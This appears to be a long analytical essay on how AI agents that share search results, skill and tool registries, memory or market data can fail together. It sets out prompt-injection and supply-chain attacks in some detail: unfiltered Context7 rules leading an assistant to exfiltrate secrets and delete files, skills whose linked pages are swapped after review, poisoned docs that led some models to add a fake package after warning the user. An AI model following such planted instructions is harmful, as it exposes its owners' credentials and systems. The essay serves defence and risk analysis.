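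A ranking update can move a whole type of page at once. PPC Land's *Vendor listicles gain 38% median traffic since Google's January demotion* (2026) describes Kevin Indig's analysis of 60,000 American searches. He found that Google had removed many listicles, articles such as "the ten best project-management tools", from the highest positions but kept them on the results page. An agent that reads only three results would have lost many of them, though one that reads ten might still have received them. Since agents often look for recommendations, such a change could alter what many of them buy, without any error or bad intent.

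In September 2026, a Google spam update overlapped with the altered pages. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google September 2026 Spam Update Phase Two Hit September 30th* (2026) reports that Google announced the update on 24 September and that it affected sites from 25 to 27 September and again on the 30th. Nozzle's altered pages peaked from 27 to 29 September. The search consultant Glenn Gabe described a site that had a real drop on the 29th, which its owner confirmed. The tool Ahrefs recorded the drop promptly, Semrush recorded it late, and Sistrix still did not show it more than a week later. A tool that too readily dismisses strange pages as altered would miss a real change like this one.

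In January 2025, Google began to require JavaScript, the programming language that browsers run, for its search results. Rankings then seemed to swing wildly, and people at first blamed a ranking update. Search Engine Land's *Is rank tracking dead?* explains that the swings came from disrupted data collection.

Personalisation, at least by location, was the easiest of the four to test in Nozzle's data. Nozzle compared 21,508 pairs of searches that used the same phrase, country and type of device, one aimed at a locality and the other at the whole country. The rates of altered pages were 7.4% and 7.5%, so local targeting does not explain the alterations. Other differences between visitors can still affect results. According to Nozzle, Google's results in 2023 depended on whether the visitor's software ran JavaScript, and some major data providers failed to distinguish the two versions for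 months, if not years.

The causes also differ in how strongly they link agents' errors. A ranking update reaches every agent on the index at the same time, much like the edited entry in the coding registry. Degradation for suspected bots reaches some requests and misses others, so it should link agents less. Suppose that over 27 days, 25% of pages are altered on three days and 6% on the other 24, which gives an average close to Nozzle's 8%. If each of a thousand agents makes its own request, and Google alters each page independently at the day's rate, the correlation between agents in receiving an altered page is

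```
m      = (3 × 0.25 + 24 × 0.06) / 27                 = 0.081
Var(q) = [3 × (0.25 - m)² + 24 × (0.06 - m)²] / 27   = 0.0036
ρ      = 0.0036 / [m(1 - m)]                         = 0.05
```

This is well below the 0.22 in the registry example, and the effective number of agents is about 20 instead of 4.5. Even on the worst days, three in four agents would receive the usual results.

Stored copies would remove that protection. In RESONEO's test, one stored copy served two unconnected ChatGPT accounts. If a search supplier stores results pages in the same way and happens to store an altered one, it can pass that page to all thousand agents, even though Google altered the results of only one request.

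## Registries of documentation, tools and skills

An agent often sees fewer alternatives to a registry entry than to a false search result, and the thousand coding agents would probably run the edited installation line without checking another source.

Registries have also grown faster than anyone can read their contents. Koi (2026), a security company, counted 2,857 skills on ClawHub, the marketplace for the open-source assistant OpenClaw, around the start of February 2026, and more than 10,700 by mid-month. By November, according to *Skill-Composer* (2026), ClawHub had over 85,000, and another platform, SkillsMP, indexed more than 4 million skill files.

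### From publication to use

A skill begins as a folder of files that its author uploads or keeps in a public code repository. The registry lists and ranks it, and an agent or its owner chooses it. The agent then loads the instructions and carries them out. There may be a check at each stage, but something can change after every one of them:

| Stage | Usual check | What can change afterwards |
|---|---|---|
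| Publication | A maintainer's review, or only a valid account | The author can edit the entry |
| Listing | An automatic scan of the submitted files | The files, and any page they link to |
| Ranking | Match with the query, often combined with downloads or stars | Somebody can inflate the counts |
| Selection | The agent reads the name and description | The instructions behind an unchanged description |
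| Loading | Often none | An update can replace the copy that the owner examined |
| Use | The agent's permissions, and sometimes its owner's approval | A linked page can differ at every visit |

AppSec Adventures' *Skill Issues* (2026) summarises research in which Orca Security found weaknesses at several of these stages in one prominent marketplace. Anyone could inflate a skill's install count without logging in. The marketplace scanned a skill when its author created it and again only once it became popular, so the author could change it in between without another scan. Installing a skill silently replaced any other skill with the same name. The update command updated every installed skill at once, so an owner who wanted one fix also had to accept other authors' changes.

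Saha, Faghih and Feizi found in *Under the Hood of SKILL.md* (2026) that scanners also miss many malicious skills. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, points out that nothing isolates a skill from the agent's authority, so a malicious skill can act through any account the agent is logged in to.

### How agents find and choose an entry

*A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) distinguishes skill retrieval, which means narrowing a large pool to a short list, from skill selection, which means choosing what to use from that list. A skill's description can affect both.

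*How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) describes a search engine that compared the meaning of a task with each skill's name and description. Adding the skills' full text to the index raised the share of relevant skills that appeared in the first ten results only from 66.7% to 68.3%. Retrieval therefore depended mostly on the name and description, and about a third of the relevant skills were missing from the first ten results either way.

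Saha and colleagues tested how easily an author can influence that list. They took 100 popular ClawHub skills in five categories and added a short phrase to each, about 1% of the length of a typical file, tuned to bring the text closer in meaning to its category. When an OpenAI model measured closeness, the altered skill scored higher than the original 86% of the time. Ranked against the 20 leading skills in its category, it reached the top ten 80% of the time and the top three 56% of the time. A skill placed at random would reach the top ten about half the time but the top three only about 15% of the time, so the top-three result is better evidence of an effect.

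Real registries also take popularity into account. Saha and colleagues modelled ClawHub's ranking as

```
score = word match + closeness in meaning + 0.08 × log(1 + downloads)
```

If the logarithm is natural, a skill with 579 downloads, the sample average, gains 0.51 points, and one with ten times as many gains 0.69. A skill therefore gets much of the advantage of popularity from its first few hundred downloads. Altered skills with an average number of downloads still won 74% of comparisons. Those with no downloads won 94% against other brand-new skills, but only 40% an hour later, presumably because the other skills had gathered downloads by then.

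To test skill selection, Saha and colleagues offered an agent two versions of a skill that differed only in their descriptions. Four models chose the version with the manipulated description 77.6% of the time on average, compared with the 50% expected if they had no preference.

Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, examined the choice between tools more closely. Metadata for 367,174 tools from five registries included 169 distinct entries named "send_email", which among them used 78 different sets of parameters, the fields that a tool expects an agent to fill in. Li and colleagues then gave five current models the same requests and a choice of tools that differed in a single respect. They estimated the effect of that difference with a conditional logit model:

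```
P(tool i) = exp(βxᵢ + γᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βxⱼ + γⱼ)
```

Here xᵢ is 1 if tool i has one version of the feature and 0 if it has the other, β is the strength of the models' preference for the first version, and γᵢ is the advantage of the tool's position in the list. A preference of β multiplies the odds of choosing a tool by e^β. Among the statistically clear effects with three tools on offer, the median size of β was 3.82 for parameters, which multiplies the odds by about 46, and 1.48 for the server's name, which multiplies them by about 4.

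Some of these preferences are sensible. When Li and colleagues renamed an email tool's "to" field "recipient_id", the models chose that tool only 1% to 10% of the time, compared with 35% to 51% when the field was called "receiver". The models seem to have taken "recipient_id" to mean an identifier, which they did not have, rather than an email address. They also tended to choose a tool more often when it had a fuller description that explained the parameters.

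Position mattered most when the tools were nearly identical. When two tools for placing an order differed only in their names, all five models picked the first one listed in 92% to 100% of trials. Position had not helped Chen and colleagues' planted web pages, which differed more from their competitors. When only one of two tools could copy an email to a second person, all five models chose that tool for requests that needed a copy sent, even when it was listed second.

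If the thousand coding agents choose at random between two equivalent tools, about 500 will use each. If they all receive the tools in the same order and behave like the models in this test, at least 920 will use the same one, even if they run on models from five different companies. A fault in that tool would then reach nearly twice as many agents. Li and colleagues used simple requests, largely switched off the models' extended reasoning and never ran the tools, so agents that compare tools more carefully might not choose the same one as often.

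### Context7

Context7 is a documentation registry. Its operator, Upstash, collects documentation for software libraries and serves it over MCP directly to coding assistants such as Cursor and Claude Code. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the server had about 50,000 GitHub stars and more than 8 million downloads when Noma Security disclosed the flaw it called ContextCrush. One developer or automated system can download the same software many times, so the download figure is not a count of users.

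Context7 let a library's maintainers add "custom rules", instructions intended to help assistants interpret the documentation, and passed these rules on unchanged. Anyone with a GitHub account could register a library and write rules for it, so an assistant that looked up the library received a stranger's instructions. In Noma's demonstration, an assistant sent the contents of files that hold passwords and other settings to an attacker's repository and then deleted files from the developer's machine.

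Noma reported the flaw on 18 February 2026. Upstash started work the next day and on 23 February released a fix that filters the rules and adds other safeguards. Infosecurity Magazine found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack.

The 8 million downloads also overstate the possible reach of a single attack of this kind, because only assistants that looked up the attacker's library would have received its rules. But a dishonest maintainer of a popular library, or someone who had taken over a maintainer's account, could have reached many assistants with one edit.

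Infosecurity Magazine called the flaw critical, but the security company VulnCheck rated it medium, at 6.4 out of 10, according to *CVE-2026-75130 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD). In the components of the score, VulnCheck rated the harm to Context7 itself as none and the harm to systems that depend on it as high. This kind of score describes how bad one successful attack would be, regardless of how many users Context7 has.

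### The Context Hub test

Context Hub is an open-source tool that gives coding agents documentation submitted by contributors and accepted by maintainers. When the AI researcher Andrew Ng introduced it, he suggested that agents might need their own version of Stack Overflow, the site where programmers answer one another's questions. In LAP Blog's *"Stack Overflow for AI Agents" Sounds Great*, Mickey Shmueli reports the results of giving agents poisoned documents through Context Hub in March 2026.

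Shmueli wrote two setup guides, one for connecting an app to bank accounts through Plaid and one for taking payments through Stripe. Each told the agent to use a package that did not exist and to record it as a requirement in CLAUDE.md, the file of project guidelines that Anthropic's coding assistant reads. He ran three of Anthropic's models 40 times with each guide:

| | Haiku | Sonnet | Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
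| Added the fake package to the project, Plaid | 100% | 53% | 0% |
| Added the fake package to the project, Stripe | 100% | 35% | 0% |
| Put it in the guidelines, Plaid | 88% | 58% | 0% |
| Put it in the guidelines, Stripe | 90% | 58% | 38% |
| Warned the user, Plaid | 0% | 48% | 75% |
| Warned the user, Stripe | 0% | 48% | 23% |

Opus was the only model that reliably kept the package out of the code, but it still added the package to the guidelines file in 15 of its 40 Stripe runs. Developers normally store that file with the code, so the false requirement could spread to agents that never used Context Hub.

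Sonnet's results depended on the effort level Shmueli set. It added the package to the project in 60% of runs at the two lower settings and in 28% at the two higher ones. In some runs it warned the user about the package and added it anyway.

If the thousand agents were split equally among these three models, about 508 would add the package after reading the Plaid guide and about 450 after reading the Stripe guide. A majority vote would narrowly accept the first falsehood and reject the second. With only 40 runs per model, the margins are too small to predict a real vote, but they show how much the outcome can depend on which models the agents use, even if all thousand read the same document.

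The test favoured the attacker. Shmueli told the agents to look up the documentation and follow its setup steps, and he served the poisoned guides from his own computer, so the test does not show whether Context Hub's maintainers would have accepted them. He argues they might have, because they merged documentation within hours while proposed security fixes waited without review. He develops a competing tool, so he has an interest in Context Hub looking unsafe. But others can check his main results, because he published the records of the runs and a script searched the files for the exact package names.

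### ClawHub

Malicious skills appeared on ClawHub in large numbers in late January 2026. Koi examined all 2,857 skills then on the marketplace and classed 341 as malicious, of which 335 seemed to belong to one campaign. They posed as cryptocurrency tools, video downloaders, software updaters and, under misspelt names, ClawHub's own program. Their documentation listed another program to install first, and that program stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets.

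Other counts differ, partly because they cover different dates and places:

- OpenSourceMalware found 28 malicious skills published between 27 and 29 January and another 386 between 31 January and 2 February.
- ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) gives more than 230 on ClawHub and GitHub between 27 January and 1 February.
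- The security company Bitdefender estimated that about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analysed in the platform's first weeks were malicious, according to Unit 42.

By 16 February, Koi had found 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700. The number had more than doubled, but the share had fallen from 12% to about 8% because the marketplace had grown even faster. Snyk (2026) reports a 13% chance that a recently installed skill has a critical security flaw, but this figure doesn't measure malice, since an honest author can also write an insecure skill. All of these sources sell security products or services except ThaiCERT, Thailand's national computer emergency team.

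These figures count entries, and a malicious entry does no harm if nobody loads it. Some of the instructions were for people to paste commands into their own computers, so theft did not always depend on an agent's imported trust.

Installing different skills gives little protection if one author wrote them all. OpenSourceMalware found that all the skills it recorded in the campaign used the same control server, which a list of installed skills would not show. One owner might have installed a wallet tracker and another a video tool, and both could have lost their passwords to the same person despite having no skill in common.

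### The altered skills on skills.sh

The skills on ClawHub seem to have been malicious from the start. On skills.sh, a registry run by the software company Vercel, an attacker first built an audience with clean skills. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reports that on 2 July 2026 somebody copied the public code of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, into an account with a very similar name. By 5 July the copied skills were listed on skills.sh with text still identical to the genuine version, and one already showed 2,264 installs.

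On 11 July the attacker changed a setup guide for the skills so that an agent following it would run a program that stole passwords and access keys. The listings kept their names and install counts. That day the family ranked eighth on the registry's trending list, with 46,600 installs shown across six skills. When Zenity noticed the change late on 1 August, the total had passed 1.7 million. Vercel and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed the skills within 12 hours of Zenity's report, although copies may remain on other sites and on users' machines.

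The 1.7 million figure is a sum of install counters, not a count of people or agents. Several skills showed nearly 300,000 installs each. Because the skills shared a repository and referred to one another, a single user may have raised several counters. If every installation raised six, the total would represent about 283,000 installations, some of which could be repeats by the same user. An install also did not necessarily lead to theft, because an agent used the changed guide only when it needed to set up Paperclip. Zenity says it does not know how many victims there were.

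The same attacker also tried PyPI, the main public registry of Python packages, with much less success. Outsiders spotted one malicious package in under two hours and another within an hour, while the altered skills stayed on skills.sh for three weeks. Two packages are too few for a general comparison, but PyPI is older, and more people may be watching it for malware. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that Zenity also found dozens of other dangerous skills and hundreds of empty package names that someone had reserved, apparently for later attacks.

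### AIR's test skill

A skill can also change its effect while every file in the registry stays the same. The security firm AIR demonstrated this in June 2026 with a harmless skill that offered to build a web page using Stitch, Google's design tool. According to The Hacker News (2026), AIR submitted it to a collection of 156 skills with about 36,000 GitHub stars. The maintainers accepted it after a few days, and it then appeared with the collection's stars, which people had given before the skill existed. AIR also advertised the skill on Instagram.

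The skill told agents to follow the setup instructions on a linked page, which AIR controlled. During the review, the link led to Google's genuine documentation. After enough people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with one that told agents to run a script, which sent the user's email address to AIR. Every scanner AIR tried had marked the skill as safe because they examined only the submitted files, not the linked page. The Hacker News notes that Anthropic's documentation warns about skills that fetch outside pages, since their content can change after somebody has vetted the skill.

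AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, including some on corporate accounts, but nobody outside the company has confirmed this. The Hacker News advises scepticism because AIR was launching its own managed marketplace. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) also attributes the figure to AIR. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, verified much of the rest of AIR's account by tracing the submission, the review and the skill file on GitHub. He found the file still available on 23 September, three months after AIR published its report.

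In this case the registry distributed the link, but the shared source was the linked page. One edit to that page changed what every agent would do on its next visit. Agents that fetch instructions on a schedule would have picked up the change without a new request from their owners.

An honest author's skill can become dangerous in the same way if a page it links to lapses and someone else takes over the address. AIR claims to have found 925 live skills that relied on dead links, and to have gained control of about 134,000 agents by registering those links itself. The claim appears in *Partnering with Air*, where the investment firm Sequoia Capital explains why it is backing AIR, so both companies benefit if readers believe it. According to the same article, AIR released a scanner for skills on the day it published the research.

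### One bad entry or a compromised registry

In each of these attacks and tests, somebody added or changed individual entries, or something those entries linked to. None of the reports on ClawHub, skills.sh, Context7 or AIR's skill describes an attacker taking control of a registry itself, meaning its database, its ranking or the server that delivers its entries. Researchers have found weaknesses short of a takeover that affected whole registries, such as Context7's unfiltered rules and the install counts that Orca could inflate.

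In the earlier model, the thousand coding agents all depended on one source that was compromised on 1% of days, as they would if an attacker sometimes took over the whole registry. Suppose instead that they use 100 different entries in the registry, with ten agents on each, and that an attacker compromises each entry independently on 1% of days. Two agents that use the same entry still have an error correlation of 0.22, but two agents on different entries have a correlation of 0. Each agent shares its entry with only nine others, so

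```
effective number = 1,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.22) ≈ 330
```

| | Entries compromised separately | Whole registry compromised |
|---|---|---|
| Days with at least one bad entry | 63% | 1% |
| Mean failures per day | 16 | 16 |
| Standard deviation | 7 | 59 |
| Effective number of agents | about 330 | 4.5 |

With separate compromises, at least one entry is bad on most days, but each bad entry usually misleads only about six of the ten agents that rely on it. A takeover of the whole registry is rare but misleads about 600 agents at once. The evidence from 2026 therefore supports the left-hand column much better than the right-hand column. Like Kumar and colleagues' incident records, it doesn't provide a probability for either.

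Real agents don't use all entries equally. If half of the thousand agents used one popular skill, an attacker who altered only that skill could mislead about 300 of them. Rankings, stars and the habit of picking the first tool in a list all push agents towards the same few entries, which brings the harm from a single bad entry closer to the harm from a compromise of the whole registry.

A takeover of the registry would also be harder to stop. Vercel could remove the Paperclip copies once Zenity reported them, but an attacker who controlled the registry could restore a deleted entry, falsify its scan result and hide the warning.

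## Speed, persistence and simultaneous action

Even if an attacker took over the whole coding registry, each of the thousand agents would be affected only when it read the edited line at its next lookup. The time between lookups therefore determines how quickly the failure spreads. An agent that has already acted on the line stays affected after someone repairs it.

### How fast a bad entry reaches its readers

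Suppose each agent queries the registry at random moments, at an average rate of r queries a day. In a very short time dt, the chance that an agent makes no query is 1 - r dt. Multiplying these chances over a longer time t gives exp(-rt), so the share of agents that have read the entry at least once is

```
share reached = 1 - exp(-rt)
```

If each agent makes two queries a day, 39% of the thousand agents read the false line within six hours. The first agent reads it after 43 seconds on average, and the last few take days. If s is still 0.6, about 236 of the 393 agents that read it in those six hours install the wrong package.

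Agents that fetch on a schedule leave no such tail. If each one fetches every four hours, starting at a different time, the share rises in a straight line and reaches 100% after four hours:

| Time since the entry changed | Random, 2 queries a day | Random, 6 queries a day | Every four hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 8% | 22% | 25% |
| 4 hours | 28% | 63% | 100% |
| 6 hours | 39% | 78% | 100% |
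| 24 hours | 86% | 99.8% | 100% |

The last two columns have the same average rate, six fetches a day, and differ only in regularity. If all the schedules also started on the hour, the whole population would read the entry within the same minute.

Real agents query at different rates, which slows the later stages. Suppose half of them make 3.5 queries a day and the other half make one every two days. The average is still two a day, but after 36 hours the false line has reached 76% of the agents, compared with 95% if they all queried at that rate.

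### Caches and pinned versions

Many agents read a cache, a stored copy that software serves for a set time before it fetches a new one. A cache delays both the false line and its correction. Suppose all thousand agents read one cache that refreshes once a day, and the registry's line is false for six hours. The refresh has a 25% chance of falling within those six hours. If it doesn't, no agent sees the false line. If it does, the cache serves the false line for the next 24 hours, and 86% of the agents read it, most of them after the registry has restored the original.

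On average, 22% of the agents read the false line, compared with 39% if they had no cache. The shared cache therefore makes the failure smaller on average but much larger when it happens. If each agent had its own cache and refreshed it at its own time, the average would still be 22%, but nearly every such attack would reach about 216 agents instead of either none or 865.

An agent with a pinned version keeps using one release, regardless of later edits to the registry, until its owner chooses another. Suppose owners move to the newest version at random, once every 30 days on average, and a bad version is available for one day. Only about 3% of owners adopt it, but they then keep it for another 30 days on average. Pinning also delays corrections, including security fixes, by an average of 30 days.

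### Moltbook

In January 2026, AI agents began to take instructions at regular intervals from a single website, Moltbook, a social network where agents post and comment. An agent joined by loading a skill. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quoted the instructions in the skill for adding a check of Moltbook to the agent's list of periodic tasks. If at least four hours had passed since the last check, the agent was to fetch a file called heartbeat.md from the site, follow it and record the time. Willison warned that users had better hope the site's owner never turned on them and nobody broke into the site.

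If agents checked that file every four hours, anyone who changed it for one hour could have given new instructions to a quarter of them, and anyone who changed it for four hours could have reached them all. But four hours was the skill's minimum interval between checks. Agents that checked less often would have taken longer to get the instructions, and agents whose owners had switched them off would not have read them.

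ClawHub identified the same weakness when it flagged a Moltbook skill as suspicious. It said the skill was plausibly a normal social-network client, but noted that an operator could change agents' behaviour by editing the documents they fetched.

The security company Wiz then found a misconfigured database that allowed outsiders to read and change everything on the platform, as described in its *Hacking Moltbook*. The database contained 1.5 million API tokens, the keys that agents use to log in, along with 35,000 email addresses and agents' private messages. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Vibe-Coded Moltbook Exposes User Data, API Keys and More*, a key left visible in the site's code opened the whole database without a login.

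An intruder could have used the tokens to post as any registered agent. Okta's *Agents run amok* gives the example of an intruder taking over a popular agent to promote a cryptocurrency fraud. Other agents could have read those posts on their next visit. It is less clear that an intruder could have changed heartbeat.md, because the reports describe access to the database, and a site may store such a file elsewhere.

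Much less than this is known to have happened. The reports document exposed data, including about 4,000 private messages, but no agents that followed altered instructions. According to CPO Magazine, Wiz told Moltbook about the flaw before publishing, and the site secured the database within hours. Willison told an interviewer that most of what the agents had been reading on Moltbook was "complete slop".

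The number of agents at risk is also uncertain. Wiz counted 17,000 people behind the 1.5 million tokens, an average of about 88 each. A token shows that somebody registered an account, but not that an agent was running and checking the file every four hours. Some accounts may not have belonged to agents, since CPO Magazine notes that people could easily post while posing as agents.

Repairing a data leak within hours is quick, but if someone had changed the heartbeat file, four hours would have been enough for the change to reach every agent that kept to the schedule.

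### What a repair leaves behind

Suppose the registry's maintainers restore the correct installation line after six hours. By then, the 236 agents that accepted the false line will have installed the attacker's package. If they look up the library again, they will see the right name, but they have little reason to replace a package that seems to work.

The package stays in each project until somebody removes it, and owners may also have to remove a malicious skill by hand. An agent with long-term memory may have saved the false name and can retrieve it in a later task without consulting the registry. The name also remains in finished work, such as a setup guide that the agent has sent to a customer. If the package stole a password, deleting the package does not make the password safe again.

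Franklin and colleagues review experiments that attacked agents' memories. In one, poisoning a small part of the memory made agents behave as the attacker wanted in more than 80% of attempts, while their other behaviour hardly changed. In another, Dong and others inserted false records through a series of crafted interactions, without direct access to the memory. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) includes in its threat model for financial agents a planted instruction that enters an agent's memory and influences its decisions in later sessions.

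Cleaning up quickly can matter as much as repairing the source quickly. Suppose the owners of the 236 projects take ten days on average to find and remove the package. A line that was false for six hours then leaves the projects with the package for a total of about 2,360 days. Restoring the line in three hours would have reduced the number of projects to about 133 and the total to 1,330 days. Halving the clean-up time to five days would have reduced the total slightly more, to 1,180 days. But one maintainer can restore the line, while the clean-up depends on 236 owners, each of whom first has to learn that something is wrong.

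### Why selling together costs more

A mistaken sale, unlike a wrong package, costs more when many other agents are selling at the same time.

Suppose buyers will take 100 shares at $100, another 100 at $99, and so on down, and new buyers replace them by the next day. If ten agents each sell one share by mistake, they all get $100. If 604 agents do so at once, they fill all the orders at the six highest prices, and the last four shares sell for $94. Together the agents receive $1,524 less than if they had sold in small groups on separate days. The loss grows roughly with the square of the number of sellers, and a common source looks worst when losses grow this way.

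Buyers may also withdraw when they see the price falling. If the remaining buyers would take only 20 shares at each price, the same 604 sales would push the price down to $70 and cost the sellers $8,820. Agents that never read the false story may then sell because the price has dropped, making the price itself a shared source.

False stories set off sudden falls like this before anyone traded with language-model agents, and two of the cases are well documented.

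### The hacked tweet of April 2013

At 1:07:50 pm on 23 April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report falsely that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. Fortune (2013) reports that high-frequency trading firms, whose computers can trade within milliseconds, began reacting 15 seconds later. The Dow Jones index fell by 143.5 points, or 0.98%, and a three-minute plunge briefly took $136.5 billion off the S&P 500's value, according to Business Insurance's *Hackers seize AP Twitter feed, send market moving bogus message*. Newsday says the S&P 500 fell and recovered in about five seconds, but that figure may cover only part of the move.

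The Associated Press (2013) announced at 1:12 pm that the tweet was false. Oil prices had also dipped and recovered, and the yield on US government bonds had briefly dropped as traders moved money to safety. All the major share indexes ended the day higher.

Accounts differ on who sold first. Eric Hunsader of the market research firm Nanex told Fortune that it was probably people, and the 15-second delay supports him, since that is a long time for a trading algorithm. Fortune adds that most algorithms reacted only to specific events, such as the monthly jobs figures. The Wall Street Journal article *Hoax Shows Growth in Algorithmic Trading* (Rogow, 2013) says instead that a program started the selling when it matched words such as "explosion" and "White House". The programmers and traders Rogow interviewed thought the program could have belonged to quite a small firm, but regulators had not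 identified it. R&D World, reporting on a later academic study, says nobody knows for sure what caused the crash.

There is more agreement about the next step. Hunsader and Rogow both describe programs that follow the market's direction joining in once the selling began. Someone at an algorithmic trading firm, in a CNBC report quoted by the think tank ITIF (2013), gave more weight to cancelled orders, saying that computers withdrew their offers to buy and prices fell because few buyers were left. Hunsader's estimate that 20% of the market's trading volume disappeared in 20 seconds is consistent with that. In the example of the 604 sellers, losing a fifth of the buyers would leave buyers for 80 shares at each price instead of 100.

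Some firms avoided the crash completely. Rogow reports that their programs compared the tweet with dozens of other signals, including other verified sources and the location of tweets, and stopped trading when nothing confirmed it. One of the signals was the movement of the whole market, which is a weaker check than it seems because once other programs had begun to sell, the falling market would have appeared to confirm the story.

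### The old United Airlines story

*The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock* (Carvalho, Klagge and Moench, 2009) traces the United Airlines case, which involved no hacking, to a 2002 Chicago Tribune article about the bankruptcy of United's parent company. On Sunday 7 September 2008, the article apparently appeared without a date among the most-viewed business stories on the website of the Sun-Sentinel, a Florida newspaper. A Google News program found and indexed it. The next morning, an employee of a financial information company came across it while searching for recent bankruptcies.

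| Time on 8 September | Event | Share price |
|---|---|---|
| Previous close | | $12.30 |
| 10:53 | The employee sends a summary to the Bloomberg Professional service | $11.85 |
| 10:57 | The price starts to fall sharply | |
| 11:00 | Lowest point | $3.00 |
| 11:03 | A headline appears on Bloomberg News terminals | |
| 11:07 | Nasdaq halts trading | about $8 |
| 11:16 | Bloomberg reports United's denial | trading halted |
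| 12:30 | Trading resumes | about $11.25 |
| Close | | $10.92 |

The index had made a true but old article look like news. An attentive reader could have noticed that it was old, because it gave United's share price as 97 cents when the shares were trading at around $12.

There is less evidence of automated trading here than in 2013. A program indexed the article, but a person passed it on. The price reached its lowest point three minutes before the Bloomberg News headline, so programs that read only those headlines could not have started the fall. Other programs or people could have reacted to the earlier summary. Carvalho and colleagues cite Lei and Li, who found that investors sent aggressive orders to several markets at once and that trades became more frequent but not larger. Either algorithms or many people selling in a hurry could have produced this pattern.

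Much of the fall had reversed even before United's denial, but the shares still closed 11.2% below the previous day's price. Carvalho and colleagues estimated what the price would have been without the story, using a model based on the stock market, airline shares and the oil price. United's shares returned to the estimated level only on the seventh day. They tested explanations for the delay, including United's exposure to the banking crisis in the week before Lehman Brothers failed, but none could account for it. The length of the recovery is uncertain, because this was a single event and the model explained only about 40% of the variation in United's returns. Still, the price did not recover at once, even though the correction was public more than an hour before trading resumed.

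Shares in four other large American airlines also fell, although the story was not about them. They were down between 26% and 32% at their lowest and ended the day down 2.5% to 5.3%. At the lowest prices, the five companies together had lost about $3.5 billion in market value. At the close, the loss was still over $500 million.

A more recent case shows how quickly trusted outlets can repeat a false report. One Monday in April 2025, an X account with just over 1,100 followers posted that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause in most of his new tariffs. WBHM's *How a false X post about pausing tariffs* reports that the post appeared at around 10:11 am and that the market was rallying a minute later. Dozens of accounts with verification badges repeated the claim, and Reuters and CNBC soon reported it. An agent that checked the post against those two outlets would have found two apparent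 confirmations.

### From trading programs to language-model agents

Franklin and colleagues describe an attacker who publishes a fabricated financial report. Some agents trade on it, their trades move the price, and other agents react to the new price, so the attacker doesn't have to mislead every agent. Similarly, in Rogow's account of 2013, one program misread a tweet and many others followed the market. In such a chain, s matters less than in the coding registry, because an agent that would have rejected the false report can still sell in response to the price.

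The Bank of England warns in *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025) of a broader problem that can arise without a false report. It says that firms using the same few models or data sets could take increasingly correlated positions and then act alike in a crisis, which would amplify the shock. In one of the Bank's scenarios, an unknown error in a shared data library leads many firms to misjudge the same risk and misprice loans. That failure could build up for years before anyone sold assets.

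The Bank also gives reasons why AI might make markets safer. Better use of data could leave fewer firms exposed to a sudden price fall, and investment managers could tailor portfolios more closely to each client, which would make clients' holdings less alike. The Bank said that autonomous trading models did not yet appear to be widely used.

In a letter published in April 2026, Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that the Bank was taking a "wait-and-see" approach, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). The Bank is working with other countries' authorities on ways to simulate how trading agents could amplify a crisis by herding, or all moving in the same direction, according to PYMNTS's *Bank of England Probes AI Threats to UK Financial Stability*. This work is still in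 progress, so the letter doesn't establish how likely such herding is.

Early experiments with language-model trading agents have mostly been smaller in scale than a market. *Poisoning Agentic Alpha* (2026) placed manipulated content in the web sources that teams of trading agents read. None of the four team structures it tested was robust in every case. A majority vote protected a team only while the compromised agents were too few to win the vote, the same threshold as in the voting example. The share of decisions that an attack reversed did not track the money lost, so counting misled agents may be a poor way to estimate the damage.

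Cross-checking, which protected some firms in 2013, may be harder for an agent that gets all its data through one channel. *TradeTrap* (2025) describes an attack that replaces the MCP server between an agent and its data, then supplies false prices and invented X and Reddit posts to match. The signals seem to confirm one another, but they all come from the attacker.

The 2008 and 2013 cases are an imperfect guide to how AI agents would behave. The programs of 2013 matched keywords or added up scores for positive and negative words. A language model can use context, and might have detected the 97-cent share price in the United article. Chen and colleagues found that some models still accept false claims when several pages support them, so better reading reduces s, but not to zero.

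Language models are also much slower than high-frequency trading programs, so they are unlikely to cause a crash that unfolds in milliseconds. But an agent that needed ten seconds to read and decide could have taken part in both the first reaction to the tweet, which took 15 seconds, and the sharp fall in United's shares, which began four minutes after the summary appeared.

Recovery may be slower when agents fail outside finance. When a share price falls too far, traders can profit by buying, and their purchases push it back up. Nobody makes a similar profit by removing the wrong package from a thousand projects, so the error can last in each project until its owner finds it.

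## Why agreement among agents can hide the failure

An owner who doubts the installed package might ask five agents to look up the library again. If the registry entry is still false, all five may confirm the wrong package, and the owner will be more confident in it than before.

Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness*, an explainer by Chierici, Reid and O'Callaghan, argues that when agents share a weakness, a failure of the whole system looks like successful corroboration. Every agent reaches the same conclusion with high confidence, and none of them raises a problem. The explainer is about agents built on the same or similar models and recommends more varied models and methods of checking. The reasoning also holds for agents that read the same false entry, although varied models would help less in that case.

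In the registry model, unanimity gives the owner little information. Suppose that every agent that reads the false line accepts it, so s is 1. All five agents are wrong on every bad day and right on 95% of ordinary days. Unanimity is almost as common on ordinary days as on bad ones, so seeing it raises the chance that the day is bad only from 1% to 1.05%. An owner who assumed that the agents err independently, each at its average rate of 2%, would put the chance of all five being wrong at three in a billion, when it is actually one in a hundred.

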